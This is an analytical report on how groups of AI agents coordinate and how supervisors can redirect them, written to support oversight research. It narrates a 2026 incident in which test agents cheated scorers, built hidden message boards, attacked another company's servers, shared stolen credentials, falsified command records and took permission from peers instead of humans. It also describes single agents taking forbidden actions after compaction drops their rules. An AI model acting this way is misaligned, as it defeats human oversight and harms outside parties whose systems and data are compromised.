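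But PHASEONE[big]'s lead did not last, and nobody has shown that the members agreed on who outranked whom. The figures support temporary chains of delegation within particular projects, but not a single hierarchy covering 1,200 agents. Axios notes that the investigation covered a narrow set of events and used unreliable AI investigators.

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents acted as a tribe rather than a swarm. In a swarm, such as a flock of birds, each member reacts to its neighbours without a leader or shared plan. In Morris's account, human tribes rest on people's tendencies to imitate their peers, emulate members with prestige and preserve institutions from the past. Morris sees all three tendencies in the July logs, and reads HOLD, VETO and STOP as commands that let the agents act as a unit.

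The evidence is strongest for imitation, since agents copied mailboxes and joined the attack after others had. Some evidence also supports institutions, because PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a successor and agents kept to shared formats. But the signatures appeared only on the last day the investigators studied. The broken holds and the 40-second veto are also reasons to think "a coordinated unit" is too strong a description. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion and called the group "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

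The evidence for prestige is weaker. Morris connects prestige with personal sacrifice, and some agents ruined their own tasks to run experiments for the others. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment, reasoning that the coordinator expected a sacrifice and that it should "obey collective". It then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A had nothing to lose and that the result could help hundreds. KAM1196A seems to have given in, although the investigators are not certain that it ran the experiment.

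KAM1196A mentioned a coordinator, the group and a promise in its reasoning, so any of these could have persuaded it. Many agents in this position also believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they should not have seen, and so had little to lose by making the sacrifice. They were wrong, because OpenAI's scorer did not check for this.

The agents probably resembled a large volunteer project more than a company or a tribe. Members of such a project often choose their own work, a few busy organisers hand out tasks, and an organiser who loses interest can be replaced. A supervisor who removed PHASEONE[big] might therefore have slowed some projects without stopping the group.

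### Asking the board instead of a person

Almost none of the agents considered telling a human what was happening. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search all roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought about reporting the cheating or the attack. It found between 3 and 6 real cases, and none of those agents alerted anyone. The search may have missed some cases, as another of the team's searches did, but reporting was clearly very rare.

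According to GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, these agents gave two main reasons for not reporting. Some considered it outside their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. One noted that there was no user to notify. The tests had no person in the conversation, which partly explains why the agents did not report. But agents that found ways into another company's servers did not look for a way to contact their own developers.

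Some agents turned to the board instead. One saw a private key in some logs and posted a call to the other agents for urgent containment. Another had gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board to approve or veto the plan. 38148c vetoed it because writing to the owner would amount to manipulating a real person, and the other agent obeyed.

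The veto prevented a harmful act, so peer review on the board could sometimes restrain agents. But the agents who made the decision were already involved in the cheating, and the humans responsible for them knew nothing about it. An agent can be cautious and cooperative enough to ask its peers for permission and still be outside human control.

A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes some that read about the attack and judged it unethical or clearly wrong. These refusals show that joining was not automatic, but they did little to inform OpenAI, because an agent that quietly leaves the board does not alert anyone.

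### What people did

People at OpenAI saw signs of the agents' communication well before July. The dates below come from OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team at OpenAI notices an agent using a message board and accessing the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Responders link a security alert to agents using the package store as a message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
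| 4 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage of the package store |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates and takes the compromised server offline |
| 6 July | OpenAI switches to a fresh server, which erases the earlier board |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents create a new board |
| 12 July, about 01:30 UTC | Many runs end at once, including those of important coordinators of the attack |
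| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI disables 311 repositories that agents used for messages |
| 23 July | OpenAI has shut down all work involving the research model's family, apart from one version that it finds later |

OpenAI's responders replaced the server on 6 July to repair a security breach, not to break up the group. The leaders of the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and OpenAI acknowledges that erasing the board was a side effect.

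The new server removed the old messages but did not change the agents' tendencies. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were already using an improvised board, and the new board appeared about a day after the tests restarted. PHASEONE10841 worked out the method again without any old messages to learn from. Coordination may also have recurred, since one transcript from 26 June, on the earlier board, seems to describe another agent as coordinating, but a single transcript is weak evidence.

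Neither OpenAI nor the investigators describe anyone telling the agents on the new board to stop. People intervened at the infrastructure level, by changing servers, credentials and runs. The incident therefore gives no direct evidence of whether the agents would have obeyed a human instruction.

### Who ended the runs on 12 July?

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. They belonged to at least two batches that had started at different times. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Activity on the board then fell sharply, so it is unlikely that the agents carried on after their transcripts ended.

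Wijk and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not know why the runs stopped, but they think something outside the agents probably killed the runs. They reason that so many agents would not have run out of budget at the same time, and they saw no agents discussing such a moment in advance. They did not examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm this explanation.

Even if the inference is correct, the outside cause could have been a technical failure or a routine shutdown rather than a person who had noticed the attack. OpenAI's report does not explain the event, and it dates the company's decision to stop the runs to 19 July, a week later. The event on 12 July therefore does not show that humans regained control.

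The attack shrank but did not end after the main coordinators disappeared. OpenAI records that agents were still copying Hugging Face's source code early on 13 July, and CDA23 was coordinating others that day. Many ordinary members had stopped along with the coordinators, so losing workers may have reduced activity as much as losing leaders did.

Hugging Face then revoked the remaining agents' access. Some of them assumed that a service was overloaded or under maintenance and decided to wait. The board remained open because it was on OpenAI's own systems.

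A later wave of agents found the old board after 13 July and adopted the signature scheme. Wijk and colleagues did not study them, because the period they had agreed with OpenAI ended on 13 July. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access.

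## How hard is it to change what a group of agents has settled on?

The difficulty depends on the model and on what the group has settled on. The most direct experiment measured critical mass, the share of a group that must hold firmly to an alternative before the rest switch to it. In one case, a single stubborn agent could overturn the choice of a group of 48, while in another it took 16 stubborn agents in a group of 24.

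Critical mass is probably the best available measure of how far messages alone can redirect a group, because stubborn agents can influence the others only through what they tell them. But the experiments have no leaders, and the agents choose between letters, words or opinions instead of plans. The experiments measure how firmly a group holds to a shared choice, which is only indirect evidence of how firmly it would hold to a leader.

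### The naming game

In the naming game, players try to pick the same name as a partner without knowing what the partner will pick. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran it with language models. This is the experiment that started the dispute over whether models simply repeat conventions from their training data. In the main version, 24 agents on the same model chose among ten letters:

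1. Software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's memory, which starts empty, keeps the letters and points from its last five games.
5. Software picks another pair.

The prompt told each agent to maximise its own points and did not mention a wider group, so no agent was trying to bring about general agreement. Even so, groups on all four models settled on a single letter, three of them within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. When a letter happens to produce a few matches, the agents that matched keep it in memory and use it with new partners, much as early advantages are reinforced.

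Some letters won far more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a version with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 70B agents with an empty memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference, yet all 40 groups settled on M.

The preference appeared by an agent's third game. After one game, agents nearly always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that had not. After two failed games, they favored M. Agents that had played M and then Q chose M next in 85% of cases, while agents that had played Q and then M chose Q in only 45%. M therefore gained ground early, and successful matches then reinforced it. A developer who tested single agents with empty memories would have missed this preference.

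### How many stubborn agents it takes

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn settled choices. They filled every agent's memory with one letter and introduced agents that always played the other. The supplement by Ashery and colleagues lists how many it took:

| Model | Group size | Stubborn agents needed to overturn M | Stubborn agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
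| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Groups on Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without any stubborn agents, but needed ten to abandon M. A supervisor who wants to move a group towards something the model favours may therefore need very little help, while the opposite change can require nearly half the group to push for it. Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups of people switched conventions when about 25% of members pushed for the change.

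These numbers are rough. Each comes from three to ten runs, and the models are old. For most of the models, a switch counted only if it happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. The short memory probably made switching easier, because five games against stubborn partners erased every trace of the old letter. A coding agent with hours of discussion in its context and notes would keep many more reminders of the old plan.

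### The 10% threshold in theory

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) calculates the critical mass for a simpler naming game with two names, A and B. Each agent holds A, B or both. A random speaker says one of its names to a random listener. If the listener already holds that name, both agents drop the other one. If not, the listener adds it. Committed agents hold only A and never change, and everyone else starts with B.

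An ordinary agent must hear A once to add it and again to drop B. In between, it will probably talk to an agent that uses B, and it then goes back to B alone. But agents that hold both names sometimes say A, which helps the committed agents. In a very large group, this help becomes strong enough to tip everyone when the committed share passes

p_c = 5/2 − (3/2)(∛(5 + √24) − 1)² − (3/2)(∛(5 − √24) − 1)² ≈ 0.098

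Solving the model's equations shows that the change is sudden. With 5% of the group committed to A, about 89% still holds only B. That share is still about 65% when the committed minority is just below 9.8%, but once the minority passes that point, everyone switches to A. A campaign to change a group's mind could therefore appear to be failing when it is close to succeeding.

Even below the threshold, chance will eventually change what a finite group has settled on, but the average wait grows exponentially with the size of the group. Above the threshold, the average wait grows only logarithmically with group size, so doubling the group adds a fixed delay.

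The 10% figure depends on the rules. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015), the threshold falls to about 7% if only the listener updates. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives a range of 10% to 40% when some agents are more committed than others. In a simulation from *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), one committed individual converted a network of 327 when agents talked in groups instead of pairs. A supervisor should not rely on any of these figures for a real team, especially since the measured values for language models range from 0% to 67%.

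### Group size and predictability

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) examined how a group's size affects what it settles on. Because running a model separately for thousands of agents would cost too much, they measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word in a pair, given every possible memory of up to five games, and simulated groups from these probabilities. They used 11 pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive.

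Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that individual agents already had, or create one where they had none. For example, single Llama 3.1 agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Flint and colleagues call this kind of difference between a group and its members "collective misalignment". They do not mean a conflict with human values.

Larger groups were more predictable, though not in proportion to their size. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of 3 settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of 10 in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in nearly all.

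Luck matters less in larger groups, which explains the pattern. If ten agents choose at random, there is a 75% chance that they split at least 6 to 4, and such an early lead can decide the outcome. Among 1,000 agents, the chance of a split as uneven as 600 to 400 is less than one in a billion, so the slight pull that develops during the games decides the outcome nearly every time. The group size at which this happened ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

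Small pilots are a poor guide to large deployments because five agents may settle on either of two plans, while 5,000 copies of the same agents reliably settle on the same one. Flint and colleagues did not add stubborn agents, so their results do not show whether critical mass also changes with group size.

### Groups too large to agree

Agents in the naming game learn only from their own partners, but in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), each agent could see what all the others had chosen. Half the agents started with one meaningless option and half with the other. Software then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it the others' choices and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree.

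For nearly all of the ten models, one formula described the probability of choosing the first option:

P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the first option's lead as a share of the group, so a 60–40 split gives m = 0.2. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At a 60–40 split, an agent has about a 60% chance of joining the majority if β is 1, 69% if it is 2 and 77% if it is 3.

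If β is below 1, no lasting majority forms. Full agreement within a reasonable time takes a β above roughly ½ ln N, where N is the number of agents. This comes to about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Most models' majority force also weakens in larger groups, so each has a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely:

| Model | Largest group likely to agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
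| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 1,000 |

These limits apply to agents that read everyone's choices at once. In the simulations by Flint and colleagues, where agents met in pairs, groups of thousands usually agreed. A group that is too large to agree is still not easy to redirect. It has no settled choice to overturn, but it would struggle to settle on the one its supervisor prefers.

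The published version appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

### When a change outlasts the pressure

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) repeated this procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of meaningful options, such as cats or dogs, and globalism or nationalism. The paper replaced m in the formula with m + h, where h is the model's own leaning towards the first option.

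A further experiment added stubborn agents to groups of 50 agents on Gemma 3 27B and later removed them. On a question about gender, 35 stubborn agents changed the group's position, and it stayed changed after they left. On renewable energy, even after 225 stubborn agents had shifted the group, it returned to favouring renewables once they left, because the model's own leaning was too strong.

A supervisor's campaign to change a group's opinion may work only while it continues if the agents lean strongly the other way. If their leaning is weak, the change can last after the campaign ends, but an unwanted change can also outlast its cause. For some pairs of opinions, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the group were enough to cause a lasting change.

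A stronger majority force (β) makes a settled group harder to move. According to the paper's equations, if the model has no leaning of its own, overturning a group of 50 takes about 10 stubborn agents when β is 2 and about 16 when β is 3. Both De Marzo papers report that more capable models follow the majority more closely, which suggests that their groups would be harder to redirect. But in the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, more capable models were less prone to herding. Capable models may be better at judging when following others makes sense. Songs differ in appeal, but an agent choosing between meaningless options has little except the majority to guide it.

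Recent models do weigh the content of a majority's view. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including two GPT-6 models, on sentences with a missing word. They first asked each model 100 times to supply the word, then offered it a choice of words and claimed that up to ten other participants had all picked one of the model's less preferred words.

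When the invented participants chose a word that the model sometimes wrote itself, ten of them raised that word's share of the model's choices by 49 percentage points, and one raised it by 22. For a word with a very different meaning, the effect was about zero. Increasing the number of participants from five to ten made little difference. Similarly, the models in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) did not conform to a unanimous wrong majority on clear perceptual questions, although one began to conform when the prompt named the famous experiment behind the test.

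These results are fairly encouraging for a supervisor whose group has settled on something plainly wrong. They are less encouraging when the group's plan and the correction are both plausible, because the majority had the most influence in those cases.

### One voice with the missing facts

Anthropic tested whether groups can use facts that only one member knows. In this hidden-profile test, four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option. Individual agents also held facts that nobody else had, and these showed the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

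Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority, at least three of the four votes, about 85% of the time. Groups of agents on the other models did so in 17% to 36% of episodes, with 400 episodes per model. Random voting would have produced a majority for the better option about 31% of the time, so discussion helped these groups little or not at all. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the problem was combining the facts.

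A lone human trying to correct a group is in a similar position to the agent with the decisive fact, and the Mythos 5 result suggests that a capable group can listen. But Anthropic says such discussions can fail in two ways. Members may never mention what only they know, or they may not press it once a consensus has formed. A supervisor who has noticed a mistake will presumably mention it, so only the second problem applies. The published scores do not separate the two problems, so they probably exaggerate how often a group would ignore a clear correction.

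People who join a group as ordinary members may also end up following the agents. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and agents described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds with changing partners. When agents made up 12.5% of the group, it converged on descriptions that came mainly from people. At 33% and 50%, agreement was weaker than in groups made up only of people. At 75%, the group agreed strongly again, but all the main ideas in the final descriptions came from the agents. People at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI, but gradually adopted it.

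### From conventions to leaders

A leader could make a group either harder or easier to redirect than these experiments suggest. In the naming game, every ordinary agent has equal influence and will change its letter after enough failures. A leader that rarely changes its view acts more like a committed agent on the side of the old plan. It may also post more than the others. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues point out that agents respond to the opinions they see, so an agent that writes a third of the messages could have much more influence than one that writes only a few.

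On the other hand, a supervisor might need to persuade only the leader. If the other four coding agents do whatever agent 2 proposes, correcting agent 2 could redirect the whole team. This wouldn't work in the naming game, because no agent there has followers.

Agents also have different reasons for keeping a letter than for following a leader. An agent that changes its letter before the others do loses 50 points in most of its games, while one that stops following a leader may lose nothing or may duplicate a colleague's work, as in the groundwater experiment. No letter is better than another, but agents can test a leader's plan and find that it fails.

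The largest difference between a supervisor and stubborn agents is that the supervisor can write to everyone at once, and developers train models to give such instructions priority. Stubborn agents have to win over their partners one at a time. If most agents obey the supervisor, conformity then works in the supervisor's favour, but if only a few obey, the rest may influence them to return to the old behaviour.

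The share of agents that must follow an instruction for it to change the group's opinion depends on the model's leaning. On the question about gender, the opinion that Gemma leaned towards won in some runs and lost in others when 30% of agents started out supporting it, but lost in nearly all runs when 10% did. An instruction can therefore change the group's opinion even if only a minority of agents follow it at first, as long as it supports an opinion the model already leans towards.

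Critical mass is a reasonable guide to what an ordinary peer could achieve, but it probably underestimates the influence of a supervisor whose instructions still have priority. If the agents started to treat the supervisor's messages like any other post, the supervisor would have about as much influence as one stubborn agent. In the experiment by Ashery and colleagues, leaving aside the Llama 3.1 groups that abandoned Q anyway, one stubborn agent was enough to change the group's choice only in Llama 3 groups that had settled on Q.

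### An experiment on displacing a leader

A direct test would start with groups in which a leader has emerged without being appointed. Researchers would first have to confirm that the other agents follow the leader and not just its plan, for example by swapping the names on posts. Five of the 707 forum runs had an emergent leader throughout. At that rate, collecting 20 such groups would take about 2,800 runs, though choosing tasks that reward a division of labour should reduce this number.

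The next step is much easier with software agents than with people, because researchers can save a group's complete state, including contexts, notes and forum, and restart it many times from the same moment. One copy would receive no message, and another would receive a single correction from the supervisor. Other copies would receive the same correction every hour, receive the same text from an unknown peer, or have a new leader appointed. In the remaining copies, researchers would add one, two or more agents that firmly support the alternative, to measure the critical mass needed to change a group that has a leader.

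The experiment would also need groups that settled on the same plan without a leader. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether agents kept the plan out of loyalty to the leader or out of habit. The alternative plan should be about as good as the existing one in some runs and clearly better in others, because agents that reject a worse plan may be right to do so.

Researchers should judge whether the correction worked by what the agents do, since an agent can acknowledge an instruction and carry on as before. They should check again several hours later, when the correction is far back in the agents' contexts and the former leader has had time to repeat its proposals. Repeating the test from states saved after one, three and six hours would show whether a leader becomes harder to displace as its record grows.

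## At what stages do humans lose the ability to redirect the agents?

Humans probably lose the ability to redirect a group of agents by messaging it when the agents start taking permission from one another instead of from people. Humans can no longer undo the group's work through infrastructure once its actions reach systems they don't run. Three earlier stages make both harder: the agents come into contact, some gain followers, and the group comes to depend on those few.

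This account combines separate findings because no known experiment follows a group through the whole sequence. In its call for research proposals, *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*, the Cooperative AI Foundation lists tools for overseeing and controlling networks of agents among the work it would like to fund.

| Stage | What changes | Sign that a group has reached it |
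|---|---|---|
| Contact | Agents can reach one another | An agent's work contains something that only another agent could have supplied |
| Differentiation | Agents follow some members more than others | Swapping the names on two agents' posts changes which proposals the others adopt |
| Dependence | Work and information pass through a few agents | Pausing one agent stalls many others |
| Substitution of authority | Agents ask peers, not people, for permission | An agent acts on a peer's approval where only a human could give it |
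| Outside effects | The group changes systems that its supervisors don't run | Ending every run leaves the change in place |

A group can skip stages or go through them in a different order. For example, a single agent can damage outside systems without any peers.

Chin and colleagues set out requirements for control, including a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Different requirements fail at different stages, which helps to explain why redirection gets harder.

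### Contact

Contact between agents mainly weakens a supervisor's ability to sense what they are doing. A supervisor who thinks that 50 agents are working separately will probably check each log on its own and miss what the agents send each other. The agents are otherwise still easy to redirect. Each agent's context holds little besides its instructions and its own work, so it contains little that could interfere with a new instruction. The supervisor can also close the channel between the agents without losing much.

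Closing one channel may not stop agents from communicating. OpenAI switched to a fresh server in July 2026, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the weak points that agents had exploited in the package store, but agents soon had a new message board. Wijk and colleagues found that agents also communicated through other fields in the store, requests for web pages with made-up names, and datasets on Hugging Face. Most of the traffic stayed on the main board, but agents looking for help can evidently use many kinds of shared system to communicate.

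OpenAI also found that agents with harder tasks and more room to reason could be more likely to join the board. Giving agents solvable tasks and less room to reason might therefore prevent some contact, although OpenAI did not test this.

### Differentiation

Once agents follow some members more than others, it matters more whether the followed agents have the right goals, because a followed agent with the wrong goal can waste the whole group's time rather than only its own. Chin and colleagues call it vertical misalignment when part of a system pursues a goal that conflicts with the goal of the whole.

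The supervisor can still correct the whole group or only the leading agent, and the others know enough about the task to carry on without a leader. The supervisor can also intervene at the infrastructure level with fairly little effort, by restarting the leading agent with an empty context or removing authors' names from the shared notes.

Whether a message is enough to redirect agents probably depends on what they gain by ignoring it. Huang, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents compete for computing time. In four of six trials, some formed a coalition that took over the cheap hours and left the others short. More generally, warnings against collusion often failed when agents still benefited from colluding and nothing in the environment prevented it. An agent that follows a leader may have much less to lose by obeying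 the supervisor, so these results may overstate how often a message would fail at this stage.

### Dependence

A group depends on a few agents when the others can't carry on without them. Suppose only agent 2 has the information about how the parts of the codebase fit together. If the supervisor tells the other four coding agents to ignore agent 2, they are left without a plan. The supervisor can still end agent 2's run, but that may stop the whole team. A supervisor with only a mild suspicion may therefore be reluctant to intervene.

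Sensing also gets worse if the supervisor reads only the leading agent's summaries. Chin and colleagues list too little detail among the ways sensing fails.

Pausing an agent and counting how many others stall would directly measure how much the group depends on it. The groups that recovered quickly after Dochkina removed their hub also recovered quickly after losing a random member or having a quarter of their agents switched to another model, so they had not become dependent on the hub. But in a team that has worked together for 12 hours, much more knowledge could exist only in one agent's context.

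### Substitution of authority

At this stage, agents look to their peers for permission that only a human should give. In July, one agent found credentials for a cloud service and noted that there were no HOLDs, the board's term for requests to wait. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent reasoned that it was free to check what the credentials could access because the board did not prohibit using them outside Hugging Face. In this reasoning, the agent did not mention OpenAI's rules.

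In another case, an agent was considering taking down the program it was supposed to break into, which would almost certainly ruin its own task. A peer approved the experiment on the condition that the agent accept "permadeath", and the agent decided to go ahead.

The supervisor may now be unable to reset the group's goals. An instruction still reaches the agents, but they may treat it as one more proposal for their peers to approve. This is a prediction. Nobody is known to have told the July agents to stop, and if someone had, their training to prioritize human instructions might have held. A supervisor could test this by giving a harmless instruction that conflicts with something a peer has approved and seeing which the agents follow.

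Infrastructure-level measures don't need the agents' agreement, so they can still work. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, one of them considered creating a new login token but decided to wait. A more persistent agent might have created the token, so a supervisor also has to block ways of regaining access.

### Outside effects

At the last stage, intervention can fail even if every agent obeys. OpenAI reports that during the July attack, an agent installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Such a script can keep running after the agent has stopped, and OpenAI could not remove this one from another company's servers. Agents also stored stolen credentials in a user's account at a third company.

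Even on its own systems, OpenAI had to do much more than stop the agents. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding a whole cluster of servers, along with its database and storage.

The most useful messages at this stage go to people. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. OpenAI could stop the agents and Hugging Face could lock them out, but neither could guarantee that every copy of the private data was gone.

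### Stages of control and phases of operation

Huang and colleagues, most of whose lead authors work at the University of Notre Dame, divide the operation of a multi-agent system into five phases:

1. **Initialization.** The designer sets the agents' roles, goals and channels.
2. **Deliberation.** The agents exchange messages and update their beliefs without acting.
3. **Coordination.** They negotiate plans and divide up scarce resources.
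4. **Execution.** They act.
5. **Adaptation.** They change their behaviour in response to experience.

These phases describe what the agents are doing, while the stages describe how much humans can still change. A well-run team can go through all five phases without its supervisor losing any control.

Some of the risks that Huang and colleagues describe correspond to these stages. They place deference to authority in deliberation, where it could produce differentiation, and the monopolisation of resources in coordination, where it could produce dependence. They list lock-in, in which the system's early history determines where it ends up, as one possible outcome of adaptation.

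The July incident fits the phases less well. In the taxonomy, the designer sets the channels at the start, but OpenAI's agents built their own while working. The taxonomy also has no phase for substitution of authority. The closest risk is that agents fail to ask for clarification, whereas the July agents often asked other agents for it.

The phases still help developers decide when to check a system. For example, a developer can review roles and channels before the first run and test whether the group still responds to instructions after each round of adaptation.

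### How a single agent can exceed its authority

An agent can affect things outside itself without a leader or even a peer. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested when a single agent with a legitimate task does something it has no permission to do. They counted a loss of control only if an unauthorised action changed something outside the agent, so forbidden plans and blocked attempts did not count.

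They varied three factors independently:

- **Goal pressure.** The prompt added urgency, such as a deadline, but no extra permissions.
- **Weakened constraints.** Partway through the task, software replaced the agent's history with a summary that kept the goal and the progress but left out the rules about what not to do. Long-running agents need some summarising of this kind, called compaction, because their contexts have limited length.
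- **Unsafe opportunity.** A tool for a forbidden action became available late in the task, although the agent could still finish in a permitted way.

In one task from later in the research, the agent had to plan how to return a failed website service to an earlier version. It was not allowed to carry out the plan, and if a test failed, it had to wait for the person in charge. The test always failed, and then a tool for making the change appeared. An agent whose summary omitted the rule made the change, but the same model asked for approval when its summary included it.

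The main experiment covered all eight combinations of the three factors. Five models each did six kinds of task five times per combination, which makes 1,200 runs. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-flash, Hy4-preview, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.3-flash, and all the workplaces were simulations. The table shows how often the agents lost control, with 300 runs in each cell:

| | No unsafe opportunity | Unsafe opportunity |
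|---|---|---|
| Rules in context | 0% | 9.3% |
| Rules missing | 0% | 55.0% |

On average, weakened constraints raised the rate by 22.8 percentage points, an unsafe opportunity raised it by 32.2, and goal pressure raised it by only 3.2. The effects of the first two factors depended strongly on each other. An unsafe opportunity added 9.3 points when the rules were in context and 55.0 when they were missing, an interaction of 45.7 points.

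Pressure mattered somewhat more when the other two factors were both present, raising the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%. The effect varied by model, from an increase of 26.6 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna to a decrease of 6.7 for MiniMax-M2.7. These differences between models are rough because each model's rate in each condition is based on 30 runs.

Ying and colleagues then tried ten new kinds of task with all three factors present. The agents lost control in 62% of 250 runs, and the rate for individual models ranged from 30% for Hy4-preview to 92% for MiniMax-M2.7. When the researchers repeated the runs with the rules in context, the rate fell to zero. In a final test on four of the tasks, agents whose summaries kept the rules never lost control, while 87% of those whose summaries omitted the rules did. These four tasks had some of the highest rates, so 87% is not typical. The test still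 shows that compaction is safe if it preserves the rules.

The 9.3% violation rate in the main experiment occurred even though the agents could still see the rules. The published totals imply that all 28 violations came from one task, in which the agent had to recover a missing file using only its own project's resources, and that three of the five models together broke this rule in 28 of 30 runs. If the permitted checks failed, the agent was supposed to report that it was stuck. Many of the other tasks let the agent ask a person for approval, so agents may be most likely to break rules when obeying them means admitting failure. The July agents with impossible tasks were in a similar position.

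### Where to intervene

These results suggest that supervisors should first limit what agents can do. Agents never violated the rules without an unsafe opportunity, even when they could not see the rules. Keeping the rules in context also prevented most violations, while easing deadlines would have helped much less.

Ying and colleagues tested only single agents, so applying their findings to groups requires some inference. A leading agent's assignment could have the same effect as a bad summary if it includes the goal but omits the supervisor's limits. The agent that receives it would then break a rule it had never seen. Supervisors can guard against this by putting the limits directly into every agent's context instead of relying on the leader to repeat them.

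But missing rules probably don't explain the July attack, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised it as outside their task and joined anyway. Reminding agents of the rules may be less effective in a group whose members are already breaking them, which is another reason to also remove the opportunity to break them.

### Does a leader help or hinder control?

A leader can make a group easier to control. One supervisor can't read everything that 1,000 agents write, but can follow and correct a single leader. Jones's finding that an appointed safety lead restored safe behaviour supports this view.

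Some structure also seems to help groups cope with faults. Dochkina scored how well groups withstood shocks such as losing a member. Groups with a central coordinator scored 0.774, and groups whose agents all decided independently scored 0.589. Groups that worked in a fixed order without a coordinator scored highest, at 0.829, so the benefit does not require a leader. These scores also measure the quality of the work, not whether the group would obey a human.

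If a group recovers quickly from losing its hub, a supervisor who removes a bad leader may change very little. The July agents, for example, still had a coordinator the day after the attack's main coordinators had stopped.

A leader can also filter what humans see. Huang and colleagues simulated a medical team in which one agent recommended the treatment in the guidelines and another, introduced as a senior clinician, recommended a different one. The auditing agent and the summarising agent both deferred to the senior clinician, whose choice was the team's final answer in all ten runs. A doctor who relied on that answer could easily have missed the guideline recommendation. The designers had assigned the seniority, though, so this is only indirect evidence about emergent leaders.

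PHASEONE[big] went further by organising work on falsifying records. Nine of its first 31 assignments concerned breaking out of the agents' isolated environment and tampering with the record of their commands. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents wanted to fool an automated scorer, not people, but human investigators rely on the same records.

A leader that human supervisors appoint probably helps them keep control if they can also check the other agents' work directly. An emergent leader is riskier because the supervisors may not know which agent it is and did not choose its goals. Once they have identified it, correcting it may still be the quickest way to redirect the group, as long as they also check what its followers do next.

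### Measures that preserve redirection

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026) argues that developers should invest as seriously in the conditions under which agents interact as in making each agent safe. It is an opinion essay, but the evidence from July supports the same view. Four measures could help, though each has drawbacks.

Developers can separate teams by giving each its own storage and sending all its traffic through one gateway, as in Martin's team at Anthropic, so that a supervisor can cut contact in one step. After the incident, OpenAI began limiting its research systems to approved connections and putting two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk agents. Separation makes it harder for agents to share discoveries, so they may repeat each other's work. OpenAI also removed the package store from the agents' environment, although they had used it for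 legitimate work.

Dochkina proposes that humans alone should set a group's mission and values. The agents could propose standards for humans to approve, and would choose their own working methods. Nobody has tested this scheme on a running group. Its main drawback is that agents would have to wait for people. If 1,000 agents each asked one question an hour and each answer took a minute, about 17 people would have to answer questions full-time. Humans would therefore have to limit their approval to a few kinds of decisions, such as changing a goal or entering an outside system.

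Software can take over some of this work. OpenAI offers a mode in which a second model reviews risky actions and either blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run that OpenAI tested. The mode saves people time but makes human control depend partly on another model's judgement.

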